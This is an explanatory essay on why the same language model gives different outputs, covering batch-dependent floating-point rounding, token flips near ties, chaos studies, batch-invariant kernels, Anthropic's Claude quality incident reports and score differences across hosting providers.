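All 1,000 texts are identical for the first 102 tokens, up to a sentence giving Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 of them continue with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. The 8 in 1,000 presumably reflects how often the server formed a batch that made "New York City" score higher. It doesn't measure the model's probability for "New York City", because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small its lead. The two options may have been almost equally probable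 in every run.

He then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because the weights, the prompt and the use of parallel cores were unchanged. If thread timing had caused the differences, changing the kernels in this way would not have been enough to remove them.

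### What changes when the machine changes

Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well as the batch size. They ran four models with greedy decoding on two types of NVIDIA chip (the L40S and the A100), using two or four chips and batches of 8, 16 or 32, for a total of 12 setups. Dividing a model among more chips also regroups its sums. They tested each setup in bfloat16, in float32 and in float16, a 16-bit format with slightly finer steps than bfloat16.

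The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 setups on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The length figures are averages over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy in points, bfloat16 | Accuracy in points, float16 | Accuracy in points, float32 | Length in tokens, bfloat16 | Length in tokens, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
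| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They were allowed up to 32,768 tokens per problem, against 2,048 for the others, so there were far more chances for a token choice to flip and far more text in which the outputs could diverge afterwards. A spread of 9,190 tokens means that the same model, given the same problem and settings, could write a response several times as long on one set of chips as on another.

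In a set of 30 problems, each one counts for 3.3 points, so a spread of 9.15 points amounts to about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the accuracy of the same DeepSeek model varied by only 1.04 points in bfloat16, although more than 90 percent of its answers differed somewhere in their wording. Most of these differences evidently did not change the final answer. In float32, only 2.2 percent of the answers differed in wording.

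Yuan and colleagues also report the probabilities behind a flip. In one setup, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. In logits, "know" led by about 0.125 in the first setup and the two words were virtually tied in the second, much like the invented example above.

Studies disagree about whether larger batches increase the disturbance. With the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with small batches than with large ones. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found the opposite with four models of 8 to 12 billion weights on three NVIDIA chips (the A100, A6000 and H200) and Huawei's Ascend 910. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, using the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, found almost no trend between batch sizes of 2 and 64. The three groups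 measured different things on different software, so the direction of the effect probably depends on kernel details.

### How large the disturbances are

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, isolate the effect of the batch by comparing greedy answers from batches of various sizes with a batch-invariant reference. They counted tokens only up to the point where an answer first departed from the reference. Across five models with between 1 and 14 billion weights, 0.3 to 1.3 percent of tokens differed from the reference on mathematics and programming problems. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, the rate was 0.48 percent, or about one token in 208, which makes a difference common in a page of text.

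Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in float16, apparently on an NVIDIA T4, and compared its predictions for each text processed alone and in a batch of 32. Batching flipped 62 of 32,640 predictions. All 62 had a gap between the top two tokens of less than 0.05 when the text was processed alone, though only 4.3 percent of all predictions had gaps that small. The largest perturbation was 0.086, so a prediction with a larger gap would not have flipped. When they ran each text alone a second time, no predictions flipped, as expected if the computation is deterministic from run to run.

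The number format has a large and very regular effect. On an NVIDIA L4, the same model and the same number of predictions gave these results:

| Format | Smallest nonzero perturbation | Size that 99.9% of perturbations stay within | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |

Float16 keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16, so its steps should be 2³ = 8 times finer, and its smallest perturbation is exactly 8 times smaller. Float32 keeps 13 more binary digits than float16, and its smallest perturbation is smaller by the predicted factor of 2¹³ = 8,192. Measured in steps of their own format, the float16 and bfloat16 perturbations are the same size, and 99.9 percent of them are no larger than six steps. About half are exactly zero because the underlying error was too small to move the gap by one step.

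Whether only the smallest gaps are at risk therefore depends on the format. In bfloat16, a version of the same small model fine-tuned on school mathematics flipped at gaps of up to 0.5, with a median of 0.125. Larger models can flip at even larger gaps. When Chu and colleagues rechecked every token of Llama 3.1 8B with a gap below 2 and corrected the flips they found, 1.7 percent of the answers still differed from the reference. A few flips must therefore have happened at gaps of 2 or more, and 2 is the lead "Potter" had over "Truman" in the earlier example. In four of their five models, the reference token was always among the top three candidates in the batch. In the fifth, the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, 12 percent of flips involved a token outside the top eight, which a near tie between two words doesn't explain.

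Some batches cause no disturbance. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in bfloat16 on the L4, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8, 16 and 32 changed the gap for about 54 percent of predictions when the texts were 256 tokens long. At 512 tokens, none of these batch sizes changed any gap. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 had an effect but a batch of 32 did not. Someone who tested only at 512 tokens would therefore conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable, though tests at 384 tokens could show otherwise. On an Apple computer, the same kind of comparison gave bit-for-bit identical results at every size they tried.

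Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty suggest thinking of "a small set of arithmetic paths" instead of random noise, which doesn't easily explain this pattern. Each path is one order of addition. The shape of the batch determines the path, and two shapes with the same path give the same numbers. In one of their tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, including the number of flips, presumably because the kernel library used the same order for all three.

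*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) gives this view some independent support. Yashwanth multiplied random vectors by random matrices on an unnamed NVIDIA GPU, alone and in batches of 16. If the rounding differences had been independent random noise, the top score should have changed in about 136 of 10,000 bfloat16 trials, but it changed in none. This is evidence against treating the differences as independent noise. It doesn't show how often a chatbot will change its answer, because random matrices aren't a trained model, and the top score does change in trained models.

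### The odds move too

Rounding can shift the model's probabilities as well as its text, which weakens the claim that the weights at least fix the odds. Fu and colleagues ran each test prompt 50 times at each batch size, varying the other prompts in the batch, and recorded the probabilities instead of the chosen words. Roughly 90 percent of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 of a percentage point, but about 1 percent moved by about 5 percentage points. The unstable probabilities were mostly between 0.1 and 0.9.

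Under the formula that turns logits into probabilities, when there are two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes the top token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.125, that is 3.1 percentage points when p is 0.5, but only 0.12 points when p is 0.99. The weights, settings and prompt therefore fix the distribution only approximately, and least precisely where the top tokens are almost equally likely. These shifts may well average out in an estimate of how often a product will misbehave over millions of conversations, but they don't in the exact probability of one reply, which comes from multiplying hundreds of token probabilities that can each change slightly.

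### Settled given the batch

With greedy decoding, the same prompt can produce different outputs even when the weights and code version are fixed. One situation leads to "Queens" and another to "New York City". The output is fully determined only when the chips and the batch at every step are also fixed, including how the server divided up the requests, because these determine which kernels run and the order in which they add numbers. An engineer who had recorded all of this could replay the reply exactly, as one can replay a sampled reply from its seed.

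The rule for choosing a kernel is part of the code, as a defender of the determinacy premise can fairly point out. But the rule takes the shape of the batch as an input, and the code doesn't determine how many other people will send requests in the same fraction of a second. Their requests affect the result from outside, like the lever on Turing's wheel, though the people sending them don't know it.

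None of this variation requires physical chance, and operators can avoid it. A company that accepts slower service can install batch-invariant kernels, so that the output no longer depends on the batch. Whether weights, code and prompt determine a greedy reply on a given chip therefore depends partly on how operators run the server.

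## How far do rounding differences spread, and can they be removed?

Turing thought that small errors would stay small in a computer. In the universe at large, he wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimeter could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Discrete-state machines don't behave like that, because each click brings the machine to a definite position. If the wheel in his example stops slightly off its mark, it is still in state q2, and the next click starts from q2. He thought this held for real machines too, so that knowing the state reasonably accurately now means knowing it reasonably accurately any number of steps later.

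His argument holds up to a point for the chips that run language models. A voltage that is slightly too high still reads as a 1, and a server that processes the same batch twice gets the same numbers. But the argument only covers deviations too small to change the machine's state. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change a digit of the result. Even one changed digit puts the machine in a different state, and nothing in its design corrects the difference.

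### How a rounding difference becomes a different text

Most rounding differences don't change which token the model generates. Suppose token A's score is higher than token B's by 3 in one run and by 2.9 in another. Greedy decoding picks A both times, so both runs add the same token to the context. The difference survives only in the intermediate results that the server stores and reuses at later steps.

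If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a small rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then computed from a different context. Chu and colleagues measured one such flip in 208 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, if flips were independent, a reply of 100 tokens would have a 62 percent chance of containing no flip, and a reply of 1,000 tokens would have a chance of less than 1 percent.

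Physicists describe a system as sensitive to initial conditions when two almost identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast the two runs separate. If they start a small distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d = d₀ × exp(λt)

With a negative λ, the difference shrinks toward zero. With a λ of 0.3, it grows by about 35 percent per step, and a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ reaches 0.01 after about 100 steps. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller delays this by only 23 steps, so more precise arithmetic does not prevent it. Roughly speaking, a system is chaotic if λ is positive and the system stays within bounds but never settles into a repeating cycle.

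### Looking for chaos in language models

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, looked for this kind of growth inside a single forward pass. They slightly changed the embeddings of a prompt, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, and measured the effect on the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B they found three regimes:

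- **Stable:** the change is too small to survive rounding, and the output is identical to the last bit.
- **Chaotic:** rounding errors dominate, and the output can jump by far more than the change in the input would suggest.
- **Signal-dominated:** the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and the output responds to it as the mathematics predicts.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the stable regime ended at changes of around 10⁻¹⁰. Islam and colleagues also constructed a near tie between two tokens and tested a fine grid of tiny changes around it. About 16 percent of neighboring pairs of grid points had different winning tokens, and the map of winners had roughly 800 separate patches. Moving to 64-bit arithmetic shifted the regimes to smaller changes but did not remove them. These results help explain why a near tie can go either way, but they cover only one forward pass and don't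 measure how differences grow over a whole text. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding causes many of the failures of AI agents working in teams, but they did not test this.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied whole texts in *Chaos in reason*. They gave a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, pairs of prompts with almost identical embeddings and used greedy decoding. In about 90 percent of the pairs, both runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the runs quickly diverged.

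Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the change could not spread, and the texts stayed the same. With a window of intermediate size, the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token, and the texts again stayed the same. With a large window, the prompt remained in the window, and the texts diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that attention carries a hidden difference forward until two candidate tokens are nearly tied. But the separation came in jumps, so they could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent, and "chaos" is a looser description here than it is in physics. They also altered the embeddings directly, which is not quite the same as changing the order of addition.

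A proper exponent requires a loop that feeds back a continuous quantity. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, built one that feeds back a blend of all possible tokens. If the model gives "Potter" a probability of 0.88 and "Truman" 0.12, the next input is an average of their embeddings, weighted 88 to 12. Unlike ordinary text generation, the loop never picks a single token, so no selection step erases small differences. Its context also doesn't grow, because the model sees only a fixed prompt and the latest blend.

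The loop either settled into a cycle, such as "is it is it", or wandered chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a constant that Jones added to the model's internal state. Jones took 192 chaotic and 192 periodic settings of Qwen2.5-0.5B and ran each twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped the runs into batches. The two runs separated in 190 of the chaotic pairs, while 182 of the periodic pairs stayed together for all 1,500 steps. The most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of the chaotic pairs and 7 of the periodic ones. When the batch shapes stayed the same, the two runs in every pair were identical to the last bit.

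So the batch introduces the initial difference, and the loop's behavior determines whether it grows. But the contrast depends on very precise arithmetic. In bfloat16, almost all pairs, including the periodic ones, diverged within one or two steps. Jones says explicitly that ordinary generation is a different system, so 190 out of 192 does not estimate how often a chatbot's replies diverge.

### Do answers change, or only the wording?

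Two replies can use different words and still reach the same conclusion. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured changes in both wording and conclusions. They ran two models with greedy decoding on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The server handled the problems 8 at a time, then 64, then all at once.

| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
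|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7–94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.6–94.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed because some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Someone comparing two models' average scores could ignore the effect, but it would matter to a pupil who got one of the 33 answers. Jones found a similar rate on 256 GSM8K problems, where changing the batch altered 2.3 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy answers.

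Reasoning models appeared much less stable when Jones tested three of them. A change of batch altered between 10 and 22 percent of their answers, even though Jones sampled the reasoning using the same random numbers in both runs. All 132 changes occurred on problems where the model used up its token allowance in at least one run, which cut short its reasoning or its answer. No answer changed in the 477 cases where the model finished within the allowance both times. A larger allowance does not always prevent the changes, since one model still changed 17.2 percent of its answers when Jones raised the limit on its reasoning from 1,536 to 4,096 steps.

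When a problem has one correct answer that a competent model can reach by many routes, changing "so" to "therefore" early on rarely affects the final number. The results of Yuan and colleagues on competition mathematics suggest that answers to harder problems change more easily. The risk is greater still when the answer is a single token. If a company asks a model to answer "approve" or "reject", and the two are nearly tied, a token flip reverses the decision. Rounding differences therefore often change a model's wording but seldom change its answer, and the choices most at risk are those on which the model is nearly undecided.

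Rounding differences can also affect the weights of future models. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, one program typically generates the replies and another recalculates their probabilities to adjust the weights. Xin and colleagues found that with standard software, the two programs calculated exactly the same probabilities for between 1.0 and 47.7 percent of tokens. They also tried a training recipe already known to fail in bfloat16. With standard arithmetic, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With identical arithmetic in both programs, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse in its own experiment, and could prevent it either by matching the arithmetic or by adding a mathematical correction for the mismatch.

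### Fixing the order of addition

The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab uses one kernel configuration for every batch size. For attention, it divides long sums into pieces of a fixed size rather than a fixed number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even if another split would run faster.

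These kernels removed all variation from the lab's Feynman experiment, but they slow the server down. Generating 1,000 short replies with Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 26 seconds with standard kernels and 55 with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60 percent longer than with standard kernels.

Within a year, two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, each added an optional mode of this kind. These modes are slower, by an amount that depends heavily on the workload. In tests by Xin and colleagues, they took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the same software with standard settings. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the slower mode could handle them.

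Newer designs are much faster. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. When tuned for the expected traffic, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, one test took 4.17 times as long as it did with the right settings. *CoRun* (2026) reports that most fast kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape, so its system pads batches to a standard shape. There is good reason to keep the fast kernels, because in the *CoRun* measurements a batch-invariant matrix multiplication took up to 36.2 times as long as the standard one.

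The modes in vLLM and SGLang don't yet work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the same texts while varying the batch, how the server divided a long prompt, and whether it reused stored results. They then checked whether the logits matched to the last bit. The table shows how many of 784 comparisons matched. vLLM and SGLang used the same attention software throughout.

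| Software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 784 | 209 |
| SGLang, standard | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 784 | 291 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A mismatch here can be a difference in the last digit of one logit, so most mismatches would not change the text. They still show that a "deterministic" setting doesn't guarantee determinism. One cause is that some layers of Gemma attend only to a limited stretch of earlier text. The attention software uses the length of the longest text in the batch to decide whether to enforce that limit, and the decision affects how it groups the sums. One user's long document can therefore still change the arithmetic for another user's short question in the same batch.

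Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a system with a computer-checked proof that such conditions make no difference. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work as described. Vosti generates tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than either program's standard mode.

### Precision, rechecking and training

Another option is to use higher precision. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no flips with the float32 format, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation of a 16-bit format. About 5 percent of the logit gaps still changed slightly, so a flip remained possible when two tokens were almost exactly tied. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method uses less memory than full float32 by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for the calculation.

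A server can also recompute tokens only for requests that an operator selects. LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens the fast way, recalculates them with a fixed order of addition, and goes back to the first token that doesn't match. When Xin and colleagues compared it with Detent on Llama 3.1 8B, the median request took 15 to 20 percent longer with LLM-42 if 2 percent of requests needed repeatable output, and 3.9 to 5.1 times as long if all of them did.

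MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, saves work by rechecking a token only when the logit gap is small. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that it made whole answers from Llama 3.1 8B repeatable by rechecking 18.6 percent of the steps. The threshold is hard to choose because a few tokens flip even at gaps of 2 or more.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty themselves tried to train a model to have fewer near ties. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

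penalty = max(0, m − g)

The logit gap is g, and the target margin is m. With m = 1.5, the penalty is 1.0 for a gap of 0.5 and zero for a gap of 2. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with and without the penalty, then compared answers generated alone with answers generated in a batch of 32. The penalty reduced the share of differing answers from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but it also reduced accuracy from 35.9 to 33.1 percent.

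The remaining flips occurred at the same gaps as before, with a median of 0.125, because training makes near ties rarer but doesn't change the size of the rounding differences. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems. Unlike the other remedies, this one changes the weights, so it produces a somewhat different model rather than a repeatable version of the old one.

### What a successful remedy settles

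Qin and colleagues define determinism in a way that makes the achievement precise. Their definition holds fixed the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a calculated value. If two requests then have the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (in effect, the same seed), they must get the same logits and the same tokens, as far as both replies have progressed. In the notation used earlier:

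output = F(weights, prompt, seed, hardware and software version)

The determinacy premise is stronger when the software's results don't depend on which requests are batched together. If an operator runs such software on a specified machine and sets the seed in the code, the weights, code and prompt determine the model's reply, and other people's requests can affect only how long it takes.

The equation is still specific to a particular machine and software version. Qin and colleagues do not guarantee that outputs will match across different chips, compilers or number formats. Detent may even give different text after an operator retunes the constants it uses to choose kernels. Jones adds that in a chaotic loop, any small difference between two GPUs would grow just as a difference between batches does.

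Deterministic output also isn't necessarily correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that returned zero for every logit would be deterministic. And determinism depends on the serving software, which an operator can switch to a faster, nondeterministic mode at any time without changing the weights.

### Does determinism conceal what a model can do?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that repeatable output is the wrong goal. In their view, a language model defines a probability distribution over replies, and reducing it to one reply per prompt hides its real range of behavior. A model may look safe because that one reply is harmless, even though other replies in the distribution are dangerous. It may also look less able than it is, because some methods improve reasoning by sampling several solutions and taking a vote. They add that determinism helps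 attackers, since a prompt that produces a harmful reply once will do so every time.

They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means the output is identical, distributional reproducibility means the odds of each reply stay the same, and semantic stability means the meaning stays the same. They accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging and some audits, but want developers to prioritize the other two.

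Repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues showed that the warning about single replies is sound, but it applies to greedy decoding, which deterministic software doesn't require. Xin and colleagues generated 512 replies at temperature 1 with recorded seeds, and every reply matched its original when they repeated the runs in different batches. A tester can use 10,000 seeds, still see the same range of behavior, and replay a dangerous reply for closer study. A method that votes among several solutions can give each one its own seed.

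Existing software doesn't always offer this combination. In the same tests, SGLang's deterministic mode reproduced sampled replies only when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling. If one other request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, the results changed in all 20 tests.

Rounding differences are also a poor way to explore a model's range, because how often they change a reply depends on server traffic. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty instead of uncontrolled numerical noise, and batch-invariant kernels remove one source of that noise. Their point about attackers holds if an operator gives every user the same seed or uses greedy decoding. If each request gets a fresh seed, removing rounding differences doesn't make it easier for a user to obtain a harmful reply twice, although the operator, who has the seed, can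 reproduce it.

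## Do the same weights behave the same wherever they are run?

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replied that the model was a static file, that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded it and ran exactly the same software, and that Anthropic hadn't changed the temperature. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote. His reply, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, is close to the determinacy premise.

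That may well have been true in April 2024. But Anthropic has since published two accounts of periods when Claude did get worse for some users, and it didn't trace either decline to the weights.

### A coding assistant that got worse while its model stayed the same

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. It combines a Claude model with a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, manages its context and carries out its tool calls. In spring 2026, users reported that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the reports to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were not affected.

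The first change came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the models sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort was only slightly worse. Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 noticed the difference. They could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

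The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context so the model can later refer back to its reasons for an edit. To make resuming an idle session cheaper, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, the harness deleted it again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

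While the bug lasted, Claude Code's replies depended on how long a user paused. Suppose Ana and Ben type the same messages into the same version, but Ben takes a 70-minute lunch break halfway through. From then on, Ben's model works with only its latest piece of reasoning, while Ana's still has all of its earlier reasoning. The intended design would also have deleted Ben's older reasoning, but only once, so the length of a pause would have affected the model's input even without the bug.

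The third change accompanied the release of Opus 4.7 on April 16. Because that model tends to be wordy, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before the user's messages. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, to 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and found that the new line lowered performance on one test by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reversed the change on April 20. A 3 percent drop on one test is modest, and Anthropic doesn't name the test or say whether the figure is in percentage points.

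The model itself was the same throughout, as the unaffected API suggests, and someone could cite this to defend the premise. But a programmer who typed the same request on March 3 and March 5 got a different reasoning effort without asking for it.

### Three faults on the servers

The faults of August and September 2025 were in the servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that by then Anthropic ran Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so the servers were no longer identical, and Anthropic aimed instead for equivalent quality on all of them.

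Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) first describes a routing error that, from August 5, sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that share, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Some users were affected more than others, because once one message had gone to a wrong server, the user's next messages would probably go there too. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message. On Google's cloud platform, fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests were misrouted.

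A second fault, introduced on August 25, came from a wrong configuration on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a reply in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

The third involved a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a chip. The steps leading to it began in December 2024:

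1. Claude uses top-p sampling, usually with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, so the software has to find the most probable tokens at every step. The model is spread over dozens of chips or more, which complicates the search.
2. The model calculated its probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the part of the TPU that handles them works naturally in 32 bits. The compiler, called XLA, has a setting that lets it carry out some operations in 32 bits to save time. This setting is on by default.
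3. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on which token was most probable could disagree, and the software sometimes discarded that token. Anthropic noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround.
4. In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch. It believed that it had dealt with the root cause, so it also removed the workaround.
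5. The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used "approximate top-k", a quick way of finding the most probable tokens that tolerates mistakes among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

A simplified example shows how the mismatch in step 3 could remove a token. Suppose "Potter" is the most likely token, with a probability of 0.88. Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, and the nearest one to 0.88 is 0.8789. If one operation returns the highest probability as 0.88, and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability, the second compares the rounded value, 0.8789, with 0.88 and discards "Potter".

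The approximate top-k fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. According to Anthropic, the fault depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed it for Haiku 3.5, found that complaints about Opus 3 matched it, and could not reproduce it with Sonnet 4. The company then switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

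Ordinary rounding differences shift the odds a little, but this fault could reduce the probability of the best token to zero. The weights therefore didn't fix even the approximate odds of a reply. Even if we set the fault aside as a malfunction, the repair changed the odds too. Anthropic notes that the exact method used in the repair may change which tokens near the top-p threshold are included, and that some users may benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

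### One set of weights, many hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so many companies offer the same one to customers over the internet. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 providers each for two groups of DeepSeek models at the end of 2025. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave the 2025 AIME problems to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as served by different hosts. It requested high reasoning effort and ran the test 32 times with each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, lists the median scores:

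| Host | Median score |
|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% |
| Amazon | 83.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% |

Azure's score amounts to four fewer correct answers out of 30 than the best hosts' scores. A Microsoft employee confirmed that this was because Azure was running an old version of vLLM, which ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used medium. Microsoft updated the software, and by August 20 Azure's score was 93.3 percent.

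CompactifAI's low score probably has a different cause, since the company sells highly compressed versions of open models. A common way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. If the nearest permitted values to a weight of 0.32 are 0.25 and 0.375, the host rounds it to 0.375. Across billions of weights, such changes can add up to different answers.

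A quantized copy contains different numbers, so a defender of the view that weights and code fix behavior can fairly say that it doesn't have the same weights, though the customer may see the same model name. Low-bit weights can also be the original ones. OpenAI released most of gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, and the hosts that scored 93.3 percent may have used it unchanged. None of these scores isolates the effect of quantization, because the hosts also differ in software and settings.

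A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosts with a reference copy that it ran itself from the official weights. With gpt-oss-120b, the reference scored 37 percent on a test of tool calling, while some hosts scored only 22 percent. A tool call has to follow an exact format, and each host's software converts the model's text into calls in its own way. With GLM-5.2, the main problem was that some hosts limited the length of replies, which cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. The hosts with the strictest limits scored at most half as much as the reference on a set of very hard questions.

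The results for a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, were much closer. Most hosts were statistically indistinguishable from the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly higher. Hosts can therefore reproduce a model's average performance well if they configure it carefully, but an average doesn't show whether they give the same reply to the same question. Careful configuration involves many details. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* specifies each reference copy's chips, serving software version, number formats and startup options. It also dates every result, because hosts change their systems.

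### Where a difference of 16.6 points came from

Commercial hosts differ in many ways, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the serving software. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured that effect in *The Silent Hyperparameter* by running the models themselves. They compared five serving programs with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers. They used one NVIDIA H100 chip, 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and a batch size of one, so neither sampling nor other people's requests could affect the results. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems for two of their five models.

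| Software | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47% | 91.74% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 91.72% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 91.74% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 91.74% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 91.79% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 91.81% |

The DeepSeek model's scores differ between programs by up to 16.6 percentage points, the largest gap on this chip. On another NVIDIA chip, the L40, the largest gap was 17.2 points. Most of the 16.6-point gap comes from a default setting in Ollama and has little to do with rounding. Ollama applies a "repetition penalty" of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The usual version of this penalty divides a positive logit by 1.1, so a repeated token with a logit of 12 drops to about 10.9 and ranks below a new token with 11.5. The penalty can help when a model rambles, but a mathematical argument has to repeat its numbers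 and symbols. When Pape and colleagues switched the penalty off, accuracy rose by 11.67 points.

Ollama also inserted a start-of-text marker into a prompt that Pape and colleagues had already formatted. Removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. The two gains were measured separately and add up to more than the whole gap, so they probably overlap. LMDeploy inserted the same marker, and removing it raised the score by 4.70 points, to almost exactly the level of the other programs.

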